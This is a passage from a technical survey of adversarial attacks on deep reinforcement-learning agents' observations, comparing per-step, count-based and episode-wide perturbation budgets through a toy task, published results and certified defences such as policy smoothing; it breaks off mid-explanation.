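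| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 94 | 19 |

Planning ahead made a large difference on the robots. Earlier attacks typically made the HalfCheetah and Ant robots stop moving, while the learned adversary made them run in the wrong direction, which gave them negative returns.

The Pong row shows that, as with classifiers, a weak search that misses attacks makes the victim look safer than it is. The perturbation is 0.0002, about a twentieth of one brightness step. Against the learned adversary, the agent scores 20 out of 21 and looks almost immune. PA-AD, trained for the same number of steps, reduced the score to −21, the lowest possible.

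PA-AD can also miss the worst attack. Both PA-AD and its predecessor would find that attack if training worked perfectly, yet PA-AD did less damage on HalfCheetah. PA-AD also showed that some agents that had seemed robust were not. One Ant agent, trained to keep its actions steady within $B(s)$, had a return of 4,292 without an attack, 2,511 under the predecessor's attack and −1,296 under PA-AD.

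### Why the worst change at each step can be the wrong one

Pushing the victim away from its preferred action at every step does not always do the most harm. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample in a grid world where one exit pays +1 and another pays −1. The routes to both exits pass through the same cell and continue to the right, which is also the direction the victim prefers there. An adversary that discourages this move keeps the victim away from both exits. The most damaging attack does not interfere in that cell and misleads the victim later.

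Changing the toy task so that a wrong action at step 5, just after the bridge, loses the victim 20 points has the same effect. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.3, an adversary that changes every action knocks the victim off the bridge at step 4, and the return is 0. If the adversary instead lets the victim cross and changes all the other actions, the return is −19.

An adversary that can choose when to attack may still fail if it can't choose which wrong action the victim takes. Qiaoben and colleagues built a second grid in which the adversary may skip steps, but when it attacks, it can only steer the victim away from its preferred action. The victim then takes whichever wrong action is easiest to induce, which may not lead to the bad exit.

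Qiaoben and colleagues' own attack first trains a "deceptive policy", an agent that earns as little reward as it can in the same environment. It then perturbs each observation so that the victim imitates that policy. On Hopper this lowered the return to 112, against 637 for the learned adversary under the same limit. On HalfCheetah the learned adversary was stronger, lowering the return to −658 against −315. The deceptive policy is trained without regard to $\varepsilon$, so its low reward may depend on an action that no perturbation within the limit can make the victim take. Their guarantee therefore requires a limit loose enough for the victim to imitate the policy closely.

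He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, train a transformer on 40,000 recorded episodes of attacks to choose each perturbation using the history of states, actions and earlier perturbations. An estimated advantage guides it towards perturbations that do more damage than is typical in that state. Each perturbation is still limited separately, to an $L_2$ norm of at most 1.5 in the Atari games.

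He and colleagues report a gain of about 3% over the existing reward-based baseline, but the individual results are mixed. Against a PPO agent in Breakout that normally scores 427, their attack left 7 points, compared with 34 for Qiaoben and colleagues' method. Against a DQN agent in the same game, the two attacks left nearly the same score, at 6.6 and 6.4. In Pong, PA-AD reduced the DQN agent to −21 and the new attack reduced it to −20.96. There is little room for improvement when several attacks already bring the victim close to the lowest possible score. The gaps were larger when the adversary could not see the victim's network. In Breakout under that condition, the new attack left the DQN agent 28 points and the next best attack left 41.

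The Bellman equation suggests that memory should help an adversary only modestly. If the victim is fixed and reacts only to its current observation, the best adversary under a per-step limit can choose each perturbation from the true state alone. Memory can still help an adversary that sees only part of the state, or make a good attack easier to learn from limited data.

### One attacked step and a thousand

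A per-step limit measures a whole attack by its largest perturbation, $\max_t \|\delta_t\|$. An adversary that perturbs one frame and an adversary that perturbs every frame therefore count as equally small. In the toy task, the results are:

| Attack | Size by the per-step limit | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 only | 0.1 | 9 |
| All nine ordinary steps | 0.1 | 1 |
| Bridge only | 0.3 | 3 |

The two attacks of size 0.1 differ by 8 points of return. An attack on the bridge alone counts as three times as large as one that perturbs all nine ordinary steps, even though it makes only one perturbation and the nine perturbations add up to more.

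Episode length has a similar effect. The same $\varepsilon$ allows ten perturbations in a ten-step episode and a thousand in a thousand-step one, so a lower return in the longer task may be partly due to the larger number of perturbations.

A per-step limit matches some real threats. If a position sensor can be wrong by up to a metre at every reading, an error at one reading does not reduce the error possible at later ones, and a designer needs to know the worst case over all such errors. The limit is less suitable when each intervention uses up some of the adversary's resources or risks exposing it.

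### Limits on how fast the perturbation may change

Even for a faulty sensor or a gust of wind, a plain per-step limit allows implausible sequences. The perturbation can be at full strength in one direction at one step and at full strength in the opposite direction at the next. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, add a limit on the change between consecutive steps:

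$$\|\delta_t\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t\| \le \bar{\varepsilon}$$

Two perturbations of size at most $\varepsilon$ differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, so the extra limit has no effect once $\bar{\varepsilon}$ reaches $2\varepsilon$. At $\bar{\varepsilon} = 0$ the adversary must keep the same perturbation for the whole episode. Liang and colleagues set $\bar{\varepsilon}$ to about $\varepsilon/5$ in most of their experiments, so a complete reversal takes ten steps.

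The perturbations the adversary may choose now depend on its last one, so its state becomes the pair $(s, \delta_{t-1})$. It doesn't need any earlier history.

Limiting how much the perturbation can change from one step to the next prevents sudden strikes. Suppose that in the toy task the perturbation is limited to $\varepsilon$ = 0.3 and its change per step to $\bar{\varepsilon}$ = 0.06, that it starts from zero, and that the same direction works at every step. The adversary can then reach 0.06, 0.12, 0.18 and 0.24 at the first four steps. This is enough to change the action at steps 2 and 3, but not at step 1 or on the bridge at step 4. From step 5 onward the adversary can change every action. The victim finishes with a return of 2, compared with 0 if the limit of 0.3 were the only one. If the bridge came one step later, the adversary would reach 0.3 in time to change the action there.

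Every attack that meets both limits also meets the plain one, so the extra limit can't make the best possible attack stronger. Liang and colleagues nevertheless found that trained attacks could be stronger with it. They trained adversaries against an agent that used WocaR, a defence meant to protect against worst-case perturbations. The attack worked well at $\bar{\varepsilon}$ = 0.02, and the agent's return rose as they loosened the extra limit. They argue that a strong attack is easier to find among fewer options. A steady push in one direction also seems to be effective against a walking robot, and the WocaR agent tended to fall to one side. Training under the looser limit must have failed to find stronger attacks that the limit allowed, so the measured returns overstated the agent's robustness.

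Liang and colleagues' own defence, GRAD, trains an agent against a growing collection of adversaries, each of which learns to beat the agents trained so far. Under coupled perturbations of the observations, its average return was 45% higher than the strongest rival defence's. When the adversary perturbed the actions of a simulated humanoid instead, GRAD's lead was 40% with the coupled limit and 17% without it. The size of a defence's advantage can therefore depend on whether perturbations must change gradually, even when $\varepsilon$ is the same.

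## Limits on the number of attacked steps

A count budget limits how many steps of an episode the adversary may attack. Lin and colleagues argued for one because perturbing every frame makes detection more likely and many frames hardly matter. In Pong, a wrong move does no harm while the ball is far from the paddle, but it can lose the point when the ball is about to arrive.

### Choosing which steps to attack

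Lin and colleagues give each of the $L$ steps a switch $b_t$, which is 1 if the adversary attacks at that step and 0 if it doesn't. The adversary solves

$$\min_{b_1,\dots,b_L,\ \delta_1,\dots,\delta_L} \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_1+b_1\delta_1,\ \dots,\ s_L+b_L\delta_L)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad b_t \in \{0,1\}, \quad \sum_{t=1}^{L} b_t \le \Gamma$$

Here $R$ is the victim's return and $\Gamma$ is the count budget, which is much smaller than $L$. The formula does not limit the size of the perturbations, so any such limit must be added separately.

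This is a mixed-integer problem, meaning that some variables are whole numbers and others are continuous. An algorithm can improve a perturbation through small adjustments, but it can't adjust the choice of steps this way because each step is either attacked or not. Even a budget of ten attacks in a thousand-step episode allows about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose the steps, so Lin and colleagues used an approximate method.

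In a small, fully known task, the adversary doesn't have to try every combination. If the victim reacts only to the current observation, the adversary can work backwards as it does under a per-step budget, as long as it also keeps track of how many attacks it has left. Let $W_n(s)$ be the lowest expected return from state $s$ with $n$ attacks left, so that $W_0 = V^\pi$. Then $W_n(s)$ is the smaller of two quantities:

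$$\text{wait:} \quad \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, W_n(s')\right]$$

$$\text{attack:} \quad \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\left[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, W_{n-1}(s')\right]$$

The amount of computation grows in proportion to $\Gamma$, not exponentially with the length of the episode. This method is infeasible in a video game because there are too many possible states and perturbations.

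In the ten-step toy task, the lowest return the adversary can force is:

| Attacks allowed | Perturbations of any size | Perturbations of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 |

Without discounting, the expected loss from several attacks is the sum of the absolute values of the wrong actions' advantages along the path the victim actually takes. An attack on steps 1 to 4 causes an expected loss of 1 + 1 + 1 + 7 = 10.

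*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that uses advantages to pick a limited number of critical states. A state is critical if replacing the victim's action there with a random one would cause a large drop in performance. This test can miss a state where only one of many actions is disastrous, since a random choice would rarely select that action.

### Attacking when the victim has a strong preference

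The approximate method of Lin and colleagues, the strategically-timed attack, looks only at the current state. It measures how strongly the victim prefers its favourite action to its least favourite:

$$c(s_t) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s_t) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s_t)$$

The adversary attacks when $c(s_t)$ reaches a threshold $\beta$. For a DQN agent, it first converts the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function. When it attacks, it uses the Carlini-Wagner method to make the victim take its least preferred action.

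A higher threshold generally means fewer attacks, but it does not guarantee that the total stays below $\Gamma$. Lin and colleagues varied $\beta$ and recorded the victim's reward at each attack rate. They tested A3C and DQN agents on Ms. Pacman, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. On average, attacking 25% of the steps did as much damage as attacking all of them.

An agent's preferences are often strongest where mistakes would do the most harm, but not always. In the toy task, a DQN agent with exact Q-values would have $c = 0.46$ at ordinary steps and $c = 0.998$ on the bridge, so a threshold of 0.9 would single out the bridge. An agent that outputs probabilities directly might take the right action with probability 0.99 everywhere. Its $c$ would then be 0.98 at every step, and no threshold would single out the bridge. The DQN agent's $c$ also depends on the scale of the rewards.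 If every reward were ten times larger, its $c$ would exceed 0.999 even at ordinary steps, although the task would be the same.

*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) used the victim's value function to time attacks on an A3C agent playing Pong. The adversary applied FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ only when the estimated value of the current frame was above 1.4, since a high value should mean that the agent is close to scoring. This attack used about 120 perturbations per episode and did much more damage than perturbing every tenth frame, which used about 125.

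High-value states are also not always the ones where mistakes reduce the return most. In the toy task, the value on arrival falls from 10 at step 1 to 7 on the bridge. A threshold of 8 would therefore select steps 1 to 3 and leave the victim with a return of 7, while one attack on the bridge would leave it with 3.

In another test, Kos and Song computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the frames in between. This worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. The adversary still attacked every frame but did only a tenth of the computation, so the number of attacked frames can be a poor measure of how much the adversary computes.

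Timing rules can also conflict. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pan and Cambria, 2022) noted that some adversaries attack when the victim strongly prefers one action, to do more damage, while others attack only when its Q-values are nearly equal, to avoid notice. The paper's adversary learns its timing from a reward with two parts. One part is the share of attacks that change the victim's action minus the share of steps attacked, and the other grows as the victim's return falls. The reward sets no fixed limit on the number of attacks, but it penalizes attacking more steps and balances that penalty against damage. The first part also rewards changed actions that do no harm.

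### Predicting the damage

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a different team from the one behind PA-AD, chose steps by their consequences. Their critical point attack works as follows:

1. A neural network trained on recorded play predicts the next state from the current state and action.
2. The adversary lists the possible sequences of $N$ induced actions and predicts where each would leave the victim $M$ steps from now.
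3. A hand-written function $T(s)$ measures how dangerous a state is. The adversary compares the predicted danger with and without each attack.
4. If the absolute difference is above a threshold, the adversary attacks the next $N$ steps. Otherwise it waits one step and repeats the process.

In the racing simulator TORCS, $T$ was the car's distance from the centre of the road. The adversary considered 200 steering angles for a single attacked step and predicted the car's position three steps later. It identified the critical moments with 81.5% accuracy. Predicted reward had worked less well as a measure of danger because the predictions became inaccurate further ahead. The hand-written measure uses the absolute difference in $T$, so steering a car from the edge back to the centre would also wrongly count as a damaging attack.

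The antagonist attack doesn't need a measure of danger. A second agent learns when to attack and which action to induce, with the negative of the victim's reward as its own. During training, it may attack at most $N$ times per episode. Sun and colleagues trained versions with $N$ from 1 to 5 and looked for the smallest number that greatly reduced the victim's reward:

| Task | Strategically-timed attack | Critical point attack | Antagonist attack |
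|---|---|---|---|
| TORCS | about 80 | 1 | – |
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Inverted Pendulum | – | – | 2 |
| Hopper | – | – | 1 |
| HalfCheetah | – | – | 5 |
| Walker2d | – | – | 3 |

The last four tasks involve simulated robots in the physics engine MuJoCo. The strategically-timed attack doesn't work on these tasks because their actions are continuous. For the comparison in TORCS, Sun and colleagues trained a driver that chose among seven steering angles.

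The 80 steps in TORCS were a fifth of a 400-step episode, and many of them fell on a straight stretch of road. The driver earned more reward there and strongly preferred its usual action, so $c$ was high, but a brief steering error did little harm. The critical point attack tended to strike as the car approached a corner, when it was less stable and a single error could cause a crash.

Sun and colleagues did not define how large a loss of return counts as success, so the smallest sufficient number of attacks depends partly on their judgement of what is a large drop. The antagonist also bases its choices only on the current state, although the best choice can depend on how many attacks remain. An adversary with one attack left may do better to save it for the bridge, while one with several can also attack earlier.

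### A few pixels in a few frames

*Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) limited both the number of attacked frames and the number of changed pixels in each. The adversary could see the victim's action probabilities but not its network. It attacked when the entropy of those probabilities was low, meaning the victim was confident in its choice. A genetic algorithm then searched for pixels and new brightness values that would change the victim's action.

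The experiments covered agents trained with four algorithms on six Atari games. In most games, changing up to four pixels per attacked frame was enough to ruin the agent's play. On Qbert, changing two pixels cut a DQN agent's score from 10,000 to 0. The most extreme result was on Breakout, where changing one pixel in an average of six frames, about 1% of an average 535-frame episode, cut a DQN agent's score from 224 to 13.7. A PPO agent's score also fell sharply after attacks on 27 frames.

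Here too, the share of attacked frames is calculated from a total that varies between episodes. In Breakout, the agent loses one of its five lives each time it misses the ball, so successful attacks shorten the episode.

Entropy thresholds are also hard to compare across agents. Qu and colleagues found that DQN agents in some games seemed to withstand higher thresholds than PPO agents. They suggest that converting Q-values into probabilities left fewer frames below the threshold, so the DQN agents were simply attacked less often.

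### Driving agents and the effect of a cap

*Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024) applies a count budget to attacks on self-driving cars. It trains an adversary to cause collisions during left turns at a simulated junction without traffic lights. An episode lasts at most 30 steps. The adversary sees how many attacks it has left and what the victim is about to do, then decides whether to attack and which acceleration to induce. It earns a reward only for a collision. If it were rewarded for lowering the victim's return, it might just learn to slow the car down.

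Fan and colleagues compared this adversary with one that attacked at every step. Both used FGSM for the perturbations:

| Victim's training method | Collisions without attack | Attack at every step: collisions | Attack at every step: average attacks | Capped attack: collisions | Capped attack: average attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 98% | 17.4 | 96% | 2.5 |
| SAC | 0% | 94% | 20.1 | 88% | 2.7 |
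| TD3 | 20% | 100% | 17.4 | 94% | 2.0 |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 100% | 16.7 | 94% | 2.8 |

FNI-RL, a method designed for safe driving, gave little protection. Random attacks on the PPO driver caused collisions in only 46% of episodes despite averaging about 26 attacks, so the choice of moment and action mattered far more than the number of attacks.

The unlimited adversary attacks at every step until the episode ends, and a collision ends the episode. Its figure of about 17 attacks therefore mostly reflects how long the car drove before crashing, not how many attacks were needed to cause the crash. Some of those attacks may have contributed nothing.

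To combine collisions and attacks in one score, Fan and colleagues define attack efficiency as

$$\text{AE} = \text{collision rate} \times e^{-k \times \text{average attacks}}$$

with $k = 0.05$. For the PPO driver, the score is 0.85 for the capped attack and 0.41 for the unlimited one, a gain of more than 100%. With $k = 0.01$, the gain would be about 14%. The size of the improvement therefore depends on how heavily the score penalises each attack, and nothing about driving determines that penalty.

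The cap also differs from the average number of attacks used. When Fan and colleagues raised the cap $\Gamma$ from 5 to 10 in tests on the FNI-RL driver, the average stayed between 2.6 and 3.6, but the collision rate rose from 86% to 94%. A higher cap helps in the few episodes where early attacks fail and the adversary must try again, so a cap of three would not necessarily give the same collision rate as an average of three.

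*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* reports that infrequent image-based attacks also cause large reward losses, and that the losses grow as attacks become more frequent.

### Fewer steps can mean larger perturbations

An attack on fewer steps is not necessarily smaller, because the adversary may compensate with larger perturbations. In the toy task, one perturbation of 0.3 on the bridge lowers the return to 3. With perturbations of at most 0.1, the adversary must attack seven steps to get the same result.

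Studies of rare attacks differ widely in whether and how they limit the size of a perturbation. Lin and colleagues stopped their optimiser once the $L_\infty$ norm was below 0.007, seven times the limit that Kos and Song used. Sun and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner method, which looks for small perturbations, but they stated no maximum. Qu and colleagues allowed a pixel to take any brightness from black to white, so a one-pixel attack can have the largest possible $L_\infty$ norm.

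If the size of the perturbation is unlimited, the adversary can show the victim any observation, and the attack becomes close to taking over the controls for a few steps. Fan and colleagues tested this extreme by replacing the driver's actions directly. Against the PPO driver, this caused a collision in every episode with an average of 1.6 attacks. In this setting, the number of attacks partly reflects how easily a few wrong actions lead to failure, but it is a poor measure of how sensitive the victim's network is to small changes.

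Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, set both limits explicitly. They trained an "expert" adversary to imitate successful attacks and tested it on a PPO driver under different combinations of $\varepsilon$, an $L_\infty$ limit, and $\Gamma$:

| $\varepsilon$ | $\Gamma$ | Collisions, left turn | Collisions, motorway-style merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 51% | 16% |
| 0.05 | 7 | 67% | 53% |
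| 0.1 | 4 | 69% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 83% | 46% |

On the left turn, doubling the size limit helped the attacker about as much as allowing three more attacks. In the merging task, extra attacks helped a lot, but doubling the size limit came with fewer collisions. A looser limit can't weaken the best possible attack, so the drop must come from the imitator's imperfect choices or from chance. These figures therefore don't measure the drivers' true robustness.

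A tight cap also makes an adversary harder to train, because it gets few chances to learn which attacks work. Fan and colleagues therefore used the expert to guide a second adversary, and reduced the guidance as the second adversary improved. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\Gamma = 4$, the guided adversary caused collisions in 64% of left turns, compared with 55% for an adversary trained without the expert. Results varied by about 10 percentage points between training runs, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. In the merging task, both adversaries had a collision rate of 82.5%.

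### What one attacked step represents

Attack counts are comparable only if they cover the same stretch of play. Sun and colleagues counted attacks per "life cycle". In Breakout, two attacks were enough to make the victim miss one ball, so making it lose all five lives would take about ten. Pong has no lives, so the count there presumably covers a single point. A player needs 21 points to win, so at two attacks per point, making the victim lose the game would take at least 42.

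The percentages for the strategically-timed attack support this reading. Its six attacked steps in Pong were 9% of the total, which implies a stretch of only about 67 steps. In Breakout, five steps were 4.5%, which implies about 111 steps. These figures aren't directly comparable to the 25% that Lin and colleagues measured over whole episodes.

The effect of a limit on attacked steps also depends on how long each step lasts. Atari agents often choose an action once every four frames and repeat it in between, a setting called frame skip. Two attacked decisions then affect eight frames of the game. An agent that chose a new action on every frame could correct itself sooner, and the adversary might need up to eight attacks to keep the paddle in the wrong place for as long.

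Many of these agents also receive the last four images as one input. If the adversary alters that input just before a decision, the change affects one decision. If it alters one camera image instead, the altered image stays in the input for four decisions.

The effects of an attack can last longer in an agent with longer memory. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, tested four agents from the Dreamer family, which maintain an internal summary of past observations, on 20 simulated control tasks. With $\varepsilon$ held fixed, the adversary perturbed every frame, only the first or second half of the episode, or every $n$th frame. Early and frequent perturbations were especially harmful. Early attacks may be harmful because they corrupt the agent's memory, but an early mistake also leaves more reward to lose, even for an agent with no memory. Separating these two explanations would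 require the same test on agents without memory.

### When every attacked step costs the same

A count budget fits best when each attack uses the same amount of some resource. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, studied an adversary that jams the wireless link between a controller and a machine. While the link is jammed, the machine keeps repeating the last command it received. Jamming involves no perturbation whose size could vary, and a jammer with constant power uses energy in proportion to the number of time steps it jams.

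Haroon and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of jammed steps needed for a crash. Let $E$ measure how far the machine is from balance, with $E_0$ its starting value and $E_{\text{crit}}$ the level at which safety is lost. In a linear approximation of the machine, each jammed step multiplies $E$ by at most $G^2$, and the controller never lets $E$ grow between jams. After $N$ jammed steps, $E$ is at most $E_0 G^{2N}$, so a crash requires

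$$N \ge \frac{\log(E_{\text{crit}}/E_0)}{2 \log G}$$

For a pendulum with $G = 1.22$ and $\log(E_{\text{crit}}/E_0) = 3.29$, this gives 8.3, which rounds up to 9. The bound is highest when the jammed steps form one block, because every gap gives the controller time to recover. This does not prove that one block is always the most damaging attack.

They then measured how many steps it took to crash a standard linear controller, using either one block from the start of the episode or an adversary trained by reinforcement learning:

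| Machine | Proved minimum | One block, 95% of episodes crash | Learned adversary, average | Learned adversary, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 9 | 30 | 22.7 | 34 |
| Cart with a balanced pole | 3 | 30 | 21.9 | 35 |
| Drone | 5 | more than 80 | 18.9 | 31 |

The 30 steps last 1.5 seconds for the pendulum but 1.2 seconds for the cart, because the controllers run at different speeds. On the drone, the learned adversary often split its jamming into more than one block and crashed the drone in every episode, while a single block of 80 steps crashed it in only 91%. On the pendulum and the cart, the learned adversary needed 34 and 35 steps at the 95th percentile, no fewer than the 30 steps needed when jamming in a single block from the start. Its averages were below 30 steps, but they are not comparable with that figure, which is based on a 95% threshold.

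## Limits on the total perturbation over an episode

An episode budget limits the combined size of all the perturbations in an episode and lets the adversary choose how to divide it. A jammer with a limited battery, for example, could transmit weakly for a long time or strongly in a few bursts. The total depends on both how many steps the adversary attacks and how hard it attacks each one, whereas per-step and count budgets each limit only one of these.

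### Two norms in one limit

An episode budget needs two norms. The first measures each perturbation across the entries of one observation, and the second combines those sizes across steps. If $p$ specifies the first norm, $q$ the second, and $\Delta = (\delta_1, \dots, \delta_L)$ is the whole sequence of perturbations, the limit is

$$\|\Delta\|_{p,q} = \left(\sum_{t=1}^{L} \|\delta_t\|_p^{\,q}\right)^{1/q} \le B$$

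This is a mixed norm, and some papers write its two subscripts in the opposite order. With $q = 1$, the budget limits the sum of the perturbation sizes. With $q = 2$, it limits the square root of the sum of their squares, and if $p$ is also 2, that is the ordinary $L_2$ norm of all the episode's perturbations joined into one vector. The two earlier budgets are the extreme cases. With $q = \infty$, only the largest perturbation matters, which gives the per-step budget, and $q = 0$ stands for the number of attacked steps.

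The choice of $q$ can reverse which attack is best. In the ten-step toy task, a perturbation of 0.1 changes the action at an ordinary step and one of 0.3 changes it on the bridge. Take $B = 0.3$:

| Attack | Sum of sizes | Total $L_2$ norm | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 at all ten steps | 0.3 | 0.095 | 10 |
| 0.095 at all ten steps | 0.95 | 0.3 | 10 |
| 0.1 at three ordinary steps | 0.3 | 0.17 | 7 |
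| 0.3 on the bridge | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 0.1 at all nine ordinary steps | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 |

Spreading the perturbation evenly over all ten steps changes no action under either limit. If the budget limits the sum, the adversary can cause either three ordinary mistakes or the fall from the bridge, and the fall does more damage. If it limits the total $L_2$ norm, the best attack changes the nine actions other than the one on the bridge. Because the $L_2$ norm squares each perturbation, small ones use relatively little of the budget. Nine perturbations of size 0.1 use as much of an $L_2$ budget as one of size 0.3, but three times as much of a summed budget.

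### Keeping track of what is left

An adversary with an episode budget has to know how much it has left as well as the true state. Let $W(s,b)$ be the lowest expected return it can force from state $s$ with budget $b$ remaining. Then

$$W(s,b) = \min_{\|\delta\|_p \le b} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s+\delta)\left[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, W(s',b')\right], \qquad b' = \left(b^q - \|\delta\|_p^{\,q}\right)^{1/q}$$

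If an adversary has a budget of 0.3 and makes a first perturbation of size 0.1, it has 0.2 left under a summed limit and about 0.28 left under an $L_2$ limit.

The adversary's best choice in a state can now depend on how much of the budget is left. Suppose the victim is at step 3, just before the bridge, and the budget limits the sum of the perturbation sizes. With 0.4 left, the adversary should attack at step 3 and again on the bridge, so that the victim earns nothing more. With 0.3 left, it should wait and attack only on the bridge, so that the victim earns only 1 more. Attacking at step 3 would leave 0.2, which is too little for the attack on the bridge, and the victim would earn 5 more.

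A count budget raised the same problem, but the adversary only had to track a whole number. Here $b$ can take any value, so even in a small task, an otherwise exact solution has to approximate it with a grid of values. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning needs $b$ among its inputs to distinguish the two cases at step 3.

### Dividing a budget over the next few steps

*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) compares an adversary that plans how to use its perturbation budget with one that doesn't. Both know the victim's network and alter the victim's actions directly, for instance by changing an engine's thrust.

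The myopic attack solves a separate problem at each step $t$:

$$\min_{\delta_t}\ R(s_t, a_t+\delta_t) + \sum_{j>t} R(s_j, a_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_t\|_p \le b$$

where $R$ is here the reward at one step and $a_j$ is the victim's own choice of action. The adversary considers the future, but as if it would never attack again. The look-ahead attack chooses the perturbations for the next $H$ steps together:

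$$\min_{\delta_t, \dots, \delta_{t+H-1}}\ \sum_{j=t}^{t+H-1} R(s_j, a_j+\delta_j) + \sum_{j \ge t+H} R(s_j, a_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\Delta\|_{p,q} \le B$$

The look-ahead attack works as follows:

1. The adversary runs a copy of the victim and its environment for $H$ steps.
2. At each simulated step, it follows a gradient to find a harmful perturbation, without any limit on size.
3. It takes the list of sizes and shrinks that list until it meets the limit $B$. Each step now has its own budget.
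4. It shrinks each perturbation to fit the budget for its step.
5. It applies only the first perturbation, subtracts its size from $B$, shortens $H$ by one and plans again. When $H$ reaches zero, both return to their starting values.

The third step determines whether the attack is concentrated or spread out. Suppose the unlimited perturbations have sizes 2, 1 and 0.5, and $B = 2$. With $q = 1$, the method subtracts the same amount from every size and sets any negative result to zero, so the nearest list that meets the limit is 1.5, 0.5 and 0. With $q = 2$, it scales all the sizes by the same factor, to about 1.75, 0.87 and 0.44.

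In the published pseudocode, the adversary subtracts the size of each perturbation directly from $B$, even when $q = 2$. With $B = 2$, a first perturbation of size 1.75 would leave 0.25, whereas a consistent $L_2$ rule would leave about 0.97. Every version of the attack therefore keeps the sum of the perturbation sizes to at most $B$ within each window of $H$ steps. This makes the comparison with the myopic attack fair, because Lee and colleagues set $b = B/H$, so $H$ myopic perturbations also add up to at most $B$.

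The adversary's planning only roughly follows the formula. It replaces the real future reward with the Q-value for agents that have a Q-function. For PPO agents, it uses the probability that the policy gives to an action, assuming that likely actions are good. It also simulates the future using the victim's unperturbed actions, so it plans for states that the victim would reach without an attack. Replanning at every step corrects part of this error.

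The main test was Lunar Lander, where a PPO agent fires engines to bring a spacecraft down on a landing pad. Lee and colleagues ran ten episodes for each attack, with $B$ set to 3, 4 or 5 and $H$ to 5 or 10. At $B = 3$ and $H = 5$, only the look-ahead attack lowered the return. At $B = 5$, the myopic attack also had a visible effect, but the look-ahead attack did severe damage. Over a wider range of budgets, however, the advantage of planning shrank as $B$ increased, because both attacks approached the most damage they could do.

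Because the budget renews after every window, $B$ alone doesn't limit the total perturbation over an episode. An episode of 300 steps has 60 windows of five steps, so at $B = 3$ the perturbation sizes can add up to 180. With windows of ten steps ($H = 10$), the maximum is 90. Lee and colleagues found that attacks with the longer window were generally weaker, and much of that difference may come from halving the maximum total.

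Against the lander, spreading the perturbation over time worked better than concentrating it. With $q = 1$ the adversary made a few strong attacks, and the lander often had time to fire its engines and recover. With $q = 2$ it attacked almost continuously, and the lander drifted too far off course to recover. In the toy task, however, a concentrated attack can be best because the victim can't undo a fall from the bridge.

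The way an attack made the lander fail also affected the return. In one episode, the PPO lander touched down, took off again and hovered until time ran out, losing reward for the fuel it burned. A lander trained with a variant of DQN crashed immediately, which ended the episode before it could lose much more reward.

### Why step-by-step guarantees break down

These experiments show what two adversaries achieved. A certificate bounds the damage that any adversary within a given budget can do, so that budget is also a lower bound on the size of any attack that does more damage.

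Early certificates for agents proved that no perturbation up to a certain size could change the victim's action in a single state. If this holds at every step of an episode, the return can't change. But if the action might change at even one step, the victim may enter unchecked states, and the guarantee on the return is lost. In the toy task with a per-step limit of 0.1, nine of the ten actions can change, so a step-by-step certificate gives no useful bound on the return, even though the return can't fall below 1.

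Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certified the return directly and allowed actions to change along the way. Their adversary perturbs observations within a total $L_2$ budget:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le B$$

The adversary may choose each perturbation after seeing all the earlier states, observations and actions, so it can save its budget for the moments that matter most. In the experiments with agents that receive several recent frames at once, the adversary could change each frame only when it first appeared.

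### Policy smoothing

Before the victim acts on each observation, the defence adds independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in it. If the perturbation is small compared with $\sigma$, the victim's network receives almost the same distribution of inputs with or without the attack, so the probability of any outcome can't change much.

Let $p$ now be the probability that the noisy victim earns at least some return $c$ when nobody attacks it. Under any attack within the budget, the probability is at least

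$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. Take $p = 0.95$ and $B = \sigma$. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)$ is about 1.645, subtracting 1 leaves 0.645, and $\Phi(0.645)$ is about 0.74. The victim still earns at least $c$ in 74% of episodes, whatever the adversary does. With $B = 2\sigma$ the guarantee falls to 36%, and with $B = 3\sigma$ to 9%.

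The same formula was already known for classifiers. There, the noisy original and the noisy perturbed input follow two normal distributions whose centres are at most $B$ apart. In an episode, the adversary can react to earlier noise, for example by watching which action the victim took, so the noisy observations as a whole no longer follow a simple shifted normal distribution. Kumar and colleagues got around this in three steps:

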